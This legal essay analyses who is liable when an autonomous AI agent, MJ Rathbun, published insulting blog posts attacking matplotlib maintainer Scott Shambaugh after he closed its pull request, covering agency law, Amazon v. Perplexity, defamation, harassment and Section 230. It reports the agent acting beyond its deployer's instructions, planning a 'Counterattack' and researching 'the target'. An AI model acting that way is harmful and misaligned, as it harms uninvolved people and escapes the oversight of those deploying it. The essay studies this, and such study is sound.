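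By that test, the attack on Shambaugh was probably within the scope of the agent's work. The deployer had assigned the agent both blogging and sending pull requests, and the attack was a blog post about a rejected pull request. Its purpose, if it had one, was to get the code accepted. If a junior developer libelled a maintainer on the company blog while trying to get the company's patch merged, the company would struggle to call it a frolic. An instruction to behave well doesn't settle the matter either, since employees can be within the scope of their work while breaking the employer's rules about how to do it.

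The best argument for calling the post a frolic is that it was an act of spite. In England, the UK Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). An auditor with a grudge against Morrisons, a supermarket chain, had leaked its staff's payroll data online, and the court held that the company was not vicariously liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. But the auditor meant to hurt his employer, whereas MJ Rathbun's supposed grievance arose from the errand it was running for its deployer. It's also unclear what would count as a personal vendetta for a program with no private life.

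The word "intend" causes more trouble because software may have no intentions. A court would have to judge the agent's purpose from the outside, by looking at the task and what the post would naturally achieve. Otherwise, everything an agent without intentions did would count as a frolic, including its bug fixes, which nobody would accept. Judging purpose from the outside makes it harder for the deployer to avoid liability.

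Another reason to refuse a frolic defence here is that it would leave the victim with no one to sue. When a human employee goes on a frolic, the employee is still personally liable for their own torts, so the rule only decides who pays. Desai and Riedl describe a comparable safeguard in contract law, under which an agent who conceals the principal becomes a party to the deal, so the other side can hold the agent to it. Neither safeguard works when the agent is software, because software can't be held liable.

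(EU countries have their own versions of employer liability. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, someone who uses another person for a task is liable for unlawful harm that person does in carrying it out, but can escape by proving careful selection and supervision. That section too is about persons, so software would fit it only by analogy.)

### Amazon v. Perplexity and the tool route

An American appeals court has now taken the other route. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it would not authorise such tools in its store. Perplexity declined to use an identifying label that would have let Amazon spot and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal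 anti-hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart. In March 2026 a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. The Ninth Circuit vacated it on 4 August.

The case depended on how the assistant connects to Amazon, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. When the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser window on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions on where to go next, but they never contact Amazon's servers. The user's browser then makes the request to Amazon.

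The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, which includes a company but not a program. They held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Access means entering a system, and only the user's browser had entered Amazon's, so the person who accessed it was the user. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI-assisted browser.

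Neither of the two main precedents settled the question. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit had held a company liable for a service that caused messages to go out on Facebook's site. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a district court had refused to impose liability for a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer. Perplexity's assistant does more than the extension did, but the judges thought it decisive that Perplexity's servers had no direct contact with Amazon's.

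OpenClaw is set up in much the same way, since the deployer's machine, rather than the model company's servers, contacts GitHub. If a court applied this reasoning to MJ Rathbun, it would treat the deployer as the person who used GitHub that night.

Comet fetches what its user asks for, and the judges noted that it depends on the user's direction. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, kept its own schedule, as the deployer had told it to. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that agents with greater autonomy could still create liability under the two statutes, but the judges left that question open for the AI company. More autonomy might move some of the blame from the user to the developer, but nothing in the ruling moves it to the software.

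The ruling is also narrow because it concerns one element of one federal hacking statute and its Californian counterpart. The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on an early record, and they wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They expressly left open tort claims, which include defamation, so the decision binds no court in a case like Shambaugh's. Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the panel's decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the lawsuit continues in the lower court.

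The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law, welcomed the decision as "a win for user control". Some users may come to regret the decision, because the person in control is the natural person to sue. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, asked where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. He also expects courts to look more closely at what a software provider does for its users. A provider that does enough would become the one who acted, but no one has yet established how much is enough.

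### "A separate legal entity"

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, dealt more directly with the idea that software might be responsible for its own actions. A chatbot on Air Canada's website had wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available, and the airline refused to give it. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. As Desai and Riedl recount, the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. It held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline had to take reasonable care that its website was accurate.

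The defence was strange even on its own terms, because companies are ordinarily responsible for what their human representatives tell customers. The decision binds no other court, and it rested on a business's duty to its customers, which Shambaugh was not. It is still useful to him because the tribunal held the party that deployed the machine responsible.

### How the choice changes the deployer's defence

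If the law treats the agent as a tool, a frolic defence makes no sense, because a tool has no assigned job to depart from. A deployer who says "it acted on its own" is then defending their own conduct, by claiming that they set the agent up with ordinary care and couldn't have foreseen what it would do. They can expect questions about what they wrote in the persona file and how often they looked at the output.

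It isn't obvious which view is better for targets. Taking care usually protects the user of a tool but not an employer. But an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a wrong. Many torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or whether they were careless, and it's doubtful that a program can know or neglect anything in the legal sense. A court that took the employment comparison literally might find that nobody had committed a tort.

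The word "tool" also has two meanings. In contract law, it usually means that the software's act counts as the user's own. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms. The Ninth Circuit reasoned about access in roughly this way. In most of tort law, "tool" only identifies whose conduct the court will examine, and the claimant still has to show that this person was at fault. Lawyers on both sides can quote "a tool, not a person", but the deployer's lawyer will want the tort meaning and the target's lawyer will want the contract meaning.

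The table applies the two comparisons, under American law, to a post that is unlawful in the first place.

| What happened | Deployer as employer | Deployer as tool user |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer ordered the post | Liable, because the agent had actual authority | Liable, because it is the deployer's own act |
| The deployer set a broad task and the agent attacked unprompted | Probably liable without fault, if a program can commit a tort at all | Liable if careless in configuring or watching the agent |
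| The agent attacked despite an instruction to be polite | Probably still within the scope of the work | The instruction is some evidence of care, but weak if the deployer knew that agents ignore such lines |
| A stranger tricked the agent into it | No actual authority; the scope of the work is arguable | Liable if careless in leaving the agent open to such tricks |
| The deployer learned of the post and left it up | Ratification, if the doctrine applies to software | A new failure by someone who could have removed it |

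For the second row, which is the matplotlib case if the deployer told the truth, the employee and tool comparisons differ less in practice than in theory. Section 7.05 makes a principal liable for careless supervision, and Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* distinguishes liability for the employer's own negligence from liability for the employee's. A claim that the deployer supervised the agent badly therefore doesn't depend on whether the agent is more like an employee or a drill. A careful lawyer would probably put this claim first.

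### What legal scholars would do with the comparison

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law mostly to diagnose problems that arise whenever someone delegates work, such as the agent knowing things the principal doesn't and having discretion it could misuse. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction leaves unclear which methods the user has authorised and when the agent should check back. Employers handle such questions with incentives, monitoring and the threat of penalties. Kolt doubts that these will work on software that acts at enormous speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret, and argues for new technical and legal infrastructure.

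Desai and Riedl reply that software is often easier to monitor than a person. They also object that Kolt focuses on harm to principals and neglects the third parties whom agency law protects. The matplotlib case supports both points. The deployer could have monitored the agent just by reading its blog. The deployer lost nothing by the attack, and the person it harmed had never agreed to deal with the agent.

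They argue that agency law should guide the design of AI agents, but only by analogy. Software can't consent to a relationship and doesn't fear being sued, so rules that discipline human agents through penalties don't work on it. They would treat the old doctrines as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Their solution relies partly on the API, the interface through which one program requests a service from another. An agent can't buy blueberries unless the shop's systems cooperate, so the shop can set limits.

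That argument is persuasive for shopping but much less so for speech. A forum accepts text from anyone with an account, and a blog publishes whatever its owner's software sends. Desai and Riedl also rely on alignment training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful outputs. Their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), distinguishes an "errant tool", which exceeds its user's wishes, from a "bad tool", which helps a malicious user. They argue that alignment training makes it increasingly unlikely that an agent with a harmless objective will carry out a plan that overtly hurts someone. MJ Rathbun had a harmless objective and, by its deployer's account, carried out such a plan. One case can't refute a claim about likelihood, but someone still has to answer for unlikely harms, and better engineering doesn't help a court decide who.

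Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that people who choose to act through others get the benefits of doing so and should therefore bear the foreseeable costs. This reason for making principals pay doesn't depend on the agent being human, so it seems to apply to software fairly easily. The deployer wanted bugs fixed in scientific code without doing the work, and a volunteer bore the harm. But a business can build such costs into its prices or insure against them, while a hobbyist running an experiment has no customers to charge. Hobbyists can still take the simplest precaution, which is to turn the agent off.

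Ayres and Balkin come closest to a rule that a court could use. They describe AI programs as risky agents that lack intentions, and hold the people who use them responsible. In their view, replacing a human agent with a program should not lower anyone's duty of care. Where liability normally depends on intent, they suggest that a court could either presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions or ask whether the humans behind it took reasonable care.

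Desai and Riedl object that this way of talking makes software sound human, and could lead to programs having legal personality and shielding their owners from liability. That is rather unfair to Ayres and Balkin, who say plainly that the programs are not the responsible actors. But Ayres and Balkin's first substitute has a problem when the court imputes the presumed intention to the human. MJ Rathbun's deployer had a persona file that specified "charm over cruelty". Treating that person as having intended the cruelty would be a fiction, and the court doesn't need it because the second substitute already applies to careless deployers.

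A reasonable-care standard is harder to apply in the United States, where constitutional law sometimes protects speakers who were merely careless. A public figure who sues for defamation, for example, must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin answer that such rules exist to keep people from being frightened into silence, which can't happen to software. That's true, but the deployer would pay the damages and could be frightened into silence. A court might well require the usual proof of the human defendant's mental state, whatever it decided about the program.

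Their account also dates from before agents like MJ Rathbun became common. They assume a human user who asks a model for text, looks at the answer and decides whether to publish it, and they would require that user to take reasonable steps to check it first. When another AI agent does the prompting, they would turn to something like product liability, which is aimed at designers. MJ Rathbun falls between these cases, because software prompted the model and posted the result, but a person had set up the loop and told it to blog. The duty to check should stay with that person, since otherwise a deployer could avoid it by arranging never to see the posts.

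## When is the deployer liable for what the agent wrote?

Even if a court treated MJ Rathbun's words as its deployer's own, Shambaugh would still have to prove an ordinary defamation or harassment claim, and the attack post is a weaker basis for one than its tone suggests.

No court appears to have ruled on a claim against an individual over what their AI agent posted, and nobody seems to have filed one. Shambaugh's accounts mention no lawsuit. *When AI Speaks for Itself* (Reingold, Danaher and Burns, 2026) uses the matplotlib post as its example and predicts only that AI defamation cases "may soon commence in Canada". The rest of this section therefore applies rules that judges made for human writers to a situation they haven't yet faced.

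### Fact, opinion and invention

According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, a defamation plaintiff in the United States must prove that the defendant made a false factual claim that harms a reputation, that the claim was published, meaning someone else received it, that the defendant was at fault, and that damage resulted. The statement must also be about the plaintiff. Publication and identity are easy to prove here because the agent put Shambaugh's full name in the title of a public blog post.

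It is harder to decide whether a statement asserts a fact. The Ninth Circuit considers whether the general tenor of a piece suggests that the writer is asserting facts, whether the language is figurative or exaggerated, and whether the statement can be proved true or false. A federal judge in Oregon applied this test to a blogger, Crystal Cox, in DMLP's *Supplemental Opinion & Order* (2011). Cox had accused a bankruptcy trustee and his firm of fraud and corruption in many furious posts. The judge held that nearly all of them were protected opinion, because readers would take them as rants rather than as statements of fact. One post, which alleged that the trustee had failed to pay a particular tax bill, went to a jury.

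The attack on Shambaugh is milder than most of what Cox wrote. The table sorts some of the sentences Shambaugh quotes on The Shamblog.

| Words in the attack post | Kind of statement | Could it support an American claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "I just had my first pull request to matplotlib closed" | Provable fact | No; it is true and harmless |
| "He hid comments from other bots on the issue" | Provable fact | Only if false, and even then hiding comments is a normal part of a maintainer's job |
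| "It threatened him" | Opinion about his motives | No; the agent introduces this passage as what it thinks happened |
| "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" | Invented detail, a thought attributed to him in quotation marks | Probably not; readers know that the writer couldn't have heard it |
| "He tried to protect his little fiefdom" | Opinion, in figurative language | No |
| "It's insecurity, plain and simple" | Opinion | No |

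A better candidate for a checkable falsehood is in the agent's second post that day, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), which accuses Shambaugh of hypocrisy: "his 25% speedup merged, my 36% speedup closed". The 36% was Shambaugh's own measurement. The pull request, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, credits it to benchmarks in the issue he had written, and also gives 24% for a different case. Still, few people would think less of Shambaugh because of a dispute over whose benchmark it was.

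Shambaugh says the attack presented "hallucinated details as truth", and a defamation claim would have to start with those details. The US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that opinions lose their protection when they imply false facts. But in the passages Shambaugh quotes, it's hard to find an invented detail that would seriously damage him. A claim based on those passages alone would probably fail even if a human had written them.

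In the United States, then, people may call a maintainer insecure, egotistical, prejudiced or a hypocrite, whether they write it themselves or have an agent do it. Suing for emotional distress instead of defamation doesn't help the maintainer much. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that public figures who sue for emotional distress must still prove a false statement of fact. It later extended protection to hurtful speech about private people on matters of public concern.

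Germany is less tolerant and makes intentional insult a crime. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, recalls a research proposal from three years earlier that asked "Can a bot insult a human?" Because the crime requires intent, a deployer who knew nothing of the post has probably not committed it, however insulting the post was.

### Would anyone believe a bot?

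MJ Rathbun openly presented itself as an AI, so its deployer could argue that no reasonable reader would take its claims as fact. A similar argument worked for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, the closest American decision. ChatGPT had falsely told the journalist Fred Riehl that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds: a lack of defamatory meaning, of fault and of damages (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

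On the question of meaning, the judge relied heavily on Riehl's situation. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, ChatGPT had repeatedly warned him about errors, its answer contained contradictions, and he confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. Riehl was also using the tool himself, whereas the readers of MJ Rathbun's blog had followed a link to what looked like an ordinary angry post. About a quarter of the commenters Shambaugh saw took its side.

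A deployer sued for defamation would probably fail if they argued that readers know the agent can be wrong. Law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise it carries a considerable risk of error. HIIG says that a system that seems to work from data can look more objective than a human author with obvious interests.

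### Harm to a target who fought back

Harm is harder for Shambaugh to prove, partly because he defended himself so well. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, which includes humiliation and distress, but a jury can't presume the damage. Shambaugh worried that a future employer's chatbot would find the post and describe him as a prejudiced hypocrite. He hasn't reported losing any work, and a few days after the attack he wrote on The Shamblog that his published reply had worked, "for now".

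Defamation is harder to prove in England and Wales. Under section 1 of the *Defamation Act 2013*, a statement is not defamatory unless it "has caused or is likely to cause serious harm" to the claimant's reputation. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that serious harm depends on the statement's actual impact as well as the meaning of its words. Shambaugh's count of hostile comments would be some evidence of that impact, but it also suggests that most commenters didn't side with the agent. The fear about future employers fits the section better, because the Act's official notes confirm that the section covers harm that hasn't happened yet, though he would still need to show that such harm was likely.

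A target with no blog and no technical knowledge might find harm much easier to prove, if they could afford to sue at all.

### Why fault is the hard part

Under American defamation law, liability depends on what the defendant knew, or should have found out, about the particular statement. A private person who sues has to prove that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Lawyers call this second standard "actual malice", although it doesn't require spite.

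In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that recklessness in defamation requires evidence that the defendant actually had serious doubts about whether the statement was true. A deployer who never saw the statement can't have had those doubts.

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which created the actual malice rule, supports the deployer too. The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that it could have found by checking its own files. The Court held that having the files did not prove knowledge, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have the required state of mind themselves. Unread transcripts on a deployer's computer look a lot like those files.

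Shambaugh would probably count as a private figure, even though he had joined a public argument about AI-written code, so he would need to prove only negligence. He became widely known because of the attack, and in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) the Supreme Court held that a defendant can't turn someone into a public figure by defaming them. The deployer can at least insist on proof of negligence, because the Ninth Circuit held in Cox's case in 2014 that bloggers get the same constitutional protection as newspapers.

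In *Walters*, the judge counted OpenAI's warnings and its "industry-leading efforts" to reduce invented facts as evidence against negligence, according to Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*. MJ Rathbun's deployer also took precautions, but evidently against what the agent might do to them. By their account on The Shamblog, they ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that their personal data wouldn't leak.

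*Defamation by AI* proposes to determine fault by examining the people around the system. Deployers would face a negligence standard that varies with context, while end users would keep the protection of the actual malice standard. This distinction works for a bank that offers a chatbot to its customers, but a hobbyist running OpenClaw is both the deployer and the end user.

### England, where ignorance can hurt

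English defamation law doesn't normally require the claimant to prove carelessness, and it requires the defendant to prove that the statement was true. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had published a comic sketch about a fictional churchwarden called Artemus Jones, and a real barrister of that name sued and won. A deployer whose model invented something about a real person is in a worse position than that newspaper, because the agent's statement was actually about the person it named. Canadian law is similarly strict. Reingold and colleagues think that an individual who gives an agent objectives or rules that make a disparaging post more likely could count as its publisher.

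Some English defamation defences are harder to use for a deployer who never read the post. Under section 3 of the *Defamation Act 2013*, the defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion. A deployer who says "I never read it" comes close to admitting that. The Act is more lenient towards a defendant who publishes an opinion written by "another person", but a program isn't a person. The public-interest defence in section 4 requires the defendant to have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest, which is difficult to show if they didn't know the post existed.

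(A judge might well stretch the softer rule to cover software. Nobody has tested it.)

The deployer's best available defence is an older one, in section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996. It protects someone who was not the author, editor or commercial publisher, took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect a defamatory statement. But a person who sets up a blog and tells an agent to fill it looks rather like an editor. English courts may never reach that question if the deployer lives outside the UK, because they can then hear the claim only if England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place for it.

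### What an American target could say about fault

One argument for liability is that the deployer set the agent up carelessly. MJ Rathbun could publish without approval, and its persona file included the instruction "Call things out". The file also contained rules against being an asshole and leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley had already explained in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that language models invent accusations, complete with fake quotations, and are more likely to guess about people who rarely appear in their training data, which includes most people. Anyone who lets a model write about named volunteers can therefore foresee factual errors.

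The agent's attack on Shambaugh was harder to foresee. In February 2026 OpenClaw was about three months old, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack like it. A deployer who copied the set-up today would have much less excuse, because The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal both covered the case.

HIIG distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce harmful ones, and suggests that the second may suit cases where no human decided what to say. The argument that a deployer set up an agent carelessly relies on this second kind of responsibility. It wouldn't let a target sue over insults, though, because American courts would still require a false statement of fact.

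Careless supervision is easier to prove, but it may bring little in damages. The agent published the attack eight hours into its run, so a deployer who read the blog every morning would have found the post only after it was public. Poor supervision mostly explains why the post stayed up, and damages might cover only the harm from leaving it there. Requiring approval before each post would have prevented publication, but failing to require it is a fault in the set-up.

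The deployer did get a warning of sorts when the agent reported negative feedback, and they told it to be more professional. As they describe it, the warning concerned the reaction to the post and gave them no particular reason to think the post was false. American courts also generally judge actual malice by what the defendant knew at the time of publication, so a later warning can't establish it for an earlier post. The warning would matter a great deal for a later post. If the agent had defamed another maintainer that week, the deployer would have left it running after learning of trouble, with only that brief instruction. Shambaugh says the agent attacked no one else.

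The remaining possible basis for liability is the deployer's decision to keep the post online. Ratification is an awkward fit because MJ Rathbun never claimed to act for anybody. The rule on leaving defamatory writing on a wall is more promising. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court held that a tavern owner could be liable for defamatory graffiti about a woman in the men's room, after her husband complained and the bartender said he would remove it when he got around to it. The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach to a verse on a golf club's wall in *Byrne v Deane* (1937).

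The rule depends on the deployer knowing that the words are there. The deployer denies having read the attack before it went up, but they knew about it, and about Shambaugh's objection, by the time they wrote their statement, so they could hardly plead ignorance after that. But Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record, which makes it awkward for him to complain that the deployer left the evidence up.

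### Harassment and threats

Harassment law doesn't require a false statement, so it may seem better suited to a post full of insults. The main federal statute, *Title 18 § 2261A* on govinfo, makes it a crime to use an online service for a course of conduct that causes substantial emotional distress or would reasonably be expected to. A course of conduct requires at least two acts with a continuing purpose. The person must also act "with the intent to kill, injure, harass, intimidate" or to spy on someone for those ends. The usual maximum sentence is five years.

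If a human had written Rathbun's second post, it would be useful to a prosecutor. One heading is "Counterattack", and a note in its list of commands reads "Research the target". The post records that the agent published the attack, linked to it in a comment addressed to Shambaugh and made it "a permanent public record". The planned next steps included monitoring whether he "responds or doubles down".

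But the intent has to be the defendant's own, and nothing in the deployer's account suggests that they wanted Shambaugh harassed. The law firm Jones Walker describes a proposal by Gervais and Nay for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Their five factors include how far the system went beyond its instructions and whether it kept pursuing a goal past obstacles. MJ Rathbun would score highly on both. That might help a plaintiff in a civil case, but in a criminal case the first factor helps the deployer, because the further the agent went beyond its instructions, the weaker the evidence that the deployer intended the result.

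Threats require less, but the state must still prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view his messages as threatening violence. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023, text on FindLaw), which involved a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of them imagining her death. Colorado had convicted him only on the ground that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

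Counterman knew what he had written and disputed only how it would come across, whereas a deployer who never checks what their agent writes doesn't know the messages exist. Recklessness might still fit someone who knows that their agent has threatened people before and lets it continue. The attack on Shambaugh doesn't raise this issue, because the quoted passages threaten no violence, and a concurring opinion in *Counterman* repeats that the First Amendment covers "vituperative, abusive and inexact" speech.

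The test in England and Wales looks easier for targets to meet. The *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* forbids a course of conduct that amounts to harassment and that the person "knows or ought to know" amounts to it, so no one has to prove that the defendant meant harm. Conduct includes speech, and if there is a single target, it must occur on at least two occasions. The victim can sue for anxiety as well as financial loss.

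"Ought to know" is narrower than it sounds, because the Act's test is what a reasonable person "in possession of the same information" would think. If the deployer hasn't read the posts, the reasonable person is assumed not to have read them either. A court could hold that a reasonable person would have looked, but the wording doesn't plainly create a duty to find more information. The excuse weakens quickly once the agent reports a quarrel or the target complains, because the deployer then has more information.

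Shambaugh's case would probably fail under English harassment law because the agent's conduct was not serious enough. The agent posted about him at least twice and tagged him in a comment, all within hours, and a court might count that as two occasions. But in *Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Trust* (2006), the House of Lords said that the conduct must be oppressive and unacceptable, and grave enough to sustain criminal liability. Two sarcastic posts about a code review are much less serious than a month of daily denunciations, which an agent that runs every 30 minutes could easily produce.

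### Four deployers

The table assumes that the agent's post contains a false and damaging statement of fact, since every defamation claim fails without one. The harassment column assumes repeated and serious attacks. Neither assumption clearly holds for the matplotlib post.

| The deployer | US defamation, private target | US defamation, public figure | Defamation in England and Wales | Harassment in England and Wales |
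|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Never looked | Arguable, if the set-up was careless | No | Probably liable if the harm is serious | Probably not, for lack of information |
| (b) Saw the post and did nothing | Stronger, at least for the time after they saw it | Only if they knew or suspected it was false and leaving it up counts as publishing it | Probably liable if the harm is serious | Likely, if they let further attacks follow |
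| (c) Wrote a combative persona file | Probably liable | Unlikely, unless the file invited lies | Probably liable if the harm is serious | Arguable, if the file made such attacks predictable |
| (d) Ordered the attack | Liable if they didn't check the facts | Only if they knew of or strongly suspected the falsehood | Liable if the harm is serious | Liable |

MJ Rathbun's deployer falls between (a) and (b) by their own account, and perhaps partly under (c), depending on who wrote "Don't stand down". If Shambaugh could identify a damaging fabrication in the post, he would have a reasonable American negligence claim over how the agent was set up, but its success would be far from certain. Shambaugh could argue that the agent had permission to publish about real people and that nobody checked its facts. The deployer could cite "charm over cruelty" in the persona file and the lack of any earlier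 case.

Deployer (d)'s instruction to "write a takedown of this guy" shows clear ill will, but a public figure suing for defamation must prove actual malice, which concerns the truth of what the agent then wrote. If the deployer expected an accurate takedown and never read the result, the target could prove spite and still lose. This defence would not be available to a deployer who asked for false accusations, or who recognised the lies and approved them. An order to attack matters more under the federal harassment statute, where it could supply the required intent, provided the agent carried out a course of conduct and the posts went beyond protected opinion.

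## When does the site that hosts the posts have to answer?

Scott Shambaugh didn't know who ran MJ Rathbun, but anyone could see where it had published its attack on him. The links on The Shamblog lead to a github.io site, which GitHub hosts. GitHub is part of Microsoft, so unlike the deployer it has lawyers, money and a known address, and it could delete a post in seconds. In the United States, a target who sues such a host will almost always lose. The target has a stronger case under EU and UK law, mainly once they have complained and the host has left the post up.

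### Section 230 in the United States

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) lists three conditions for immunity, all of which must hold: the defendant is a provider or user of an online service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information. GitHub plainly runs an online service, and a libel claim over a post treats it as a publisher. It is harder to say whether someone else provided the words when software wrote them.

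A complaint from the target doesn't remove the immunity. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unidentified user advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and told readers to phone Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran received threats and told AOL, which took the advertisement down, but a similar one replaced it. He argued that AOL had a duty to act once it knew, as a distributor such as a bookshop does under traditional libel law. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so section 230 barred the claim. The judges worried that if complaints created liability, services would restrict more speech to protect themselves. Other federal appeals courts have largely adopted this reasoning, though Justice Clarence Thomas has questioned it.

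GitHub could therefore receive proof that an agent's post was false, do nothing and owe no damages. Winning against the deployer may not get the post removed either. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the author of some Yelp reviews never responded to a lawsuit over them, so the plaintiffs won by default. The California Supreme Court held that they couldn't use that judgment to make Yelp take the reviews down. An anonymous deployer is also quite likely to ignore a lawsuit.

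A host loses its immunity for content it helps to develop. Roommates.com required people looking for a flatmate to state their preferences about sex, sexual orientation and children, and housing agencies sued it for discrimination. The Ninth Circuit held in 2008 that the site had helped to develop the answers by requiring them, but that it kept its immunity for an open "Additional Comments" box. The test is whether the site contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, and the Sixth Circuit has held that mere encouragement isn't enough. An empty page on GitHub is much more like the comments box than the required questions.

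A host can also become liable by promising to remove a post and then failing to do so. The Ninth Circuit allowed a claim against Yahoo for breaking such a promise, because the claim rested on the promise rather than on Yahoo's role as a publisher. A target who receives such a promise by email should keep the message.

### When the site recommends the post

A larger exception comes from the Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had put on her feed. The Supreme Court had recently treated a platform's curated feed as the platform's own expression, protected by the First Amendment. The Third Circuit reasoned that the recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech, and that section 230 protects platforms only for other people's speech. The judges limited this reasoning to recommendations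 that don't depend on a user's specific request. If Nylah had found the video by searching for it, they wrote, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content.

The decision is an outlier, and its footnotes list rulings from seven other federal appeals courts that it may contradict. EFF, a digital rights group, argued in a brief that every other circuit has protected such editorial choices, and law professor Eric Goldman titled his response *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. The decision still binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware.

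It probably wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, since people reached MJ Rathbun's blog through links and, as far as is known, GitHub didn't recommend it to anyone. If an agent posted the same text on a social network, the network might recommend it in thousands of feeds, and a target in one of those states could sue the network for doing so. The target would still have to prove that a statement was false and that the network was at fault.

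Immunity also protects a site less if it takes years to establish. In *California v. Meta*, in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses it section 230 protection. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that this will make it harder for services of every size to end such lawsuits early. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes a similar complaint. Meta can afford to wait for the final judgment, but the volunteer who runs an astronomy forum may delete a post, or the whole forum, to avoid paying a lawyer. A bill proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham would go further and end section 230 entirely two years after becoming law.

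### The EU rule depends on what the host knows

Under article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is protected from liability for a user's illegal content only if it doesn't know about the content or removes it promptly after finding out. For damages claims, it also loses protection if it knows of facts that make the illegality apparent. Article 8 forbids any general obligation to monitor what users post.

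Under Article 16, the target can give the host this knowledge by reporting the post. Every host, even a very small one, must provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A proper notice gives the exact address of the post and explains why it is illegal. If a careful host could then tell that the post is illegal without a detailed legal examination, the host counts as knowing about it and must act or lose its protection.

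Notifying the host works well for a threat, but less well for a disputed accusation. If an agent writes that a moderator takes bribes from telescope shops, the site can't tell from the moderator's denial whether the claim is true, so the moderator needs to attach evidence. A notice about the attack on Shambaugh would probably have failed, because very little in the quoted passages is obviously illegal anywhere. But when a post is clearly unlawful, notifying the host avoids much of the difficulty of suing an absent deployer. The host's liability depends on what it knew after the notice, which the target can prove with the email they sent.

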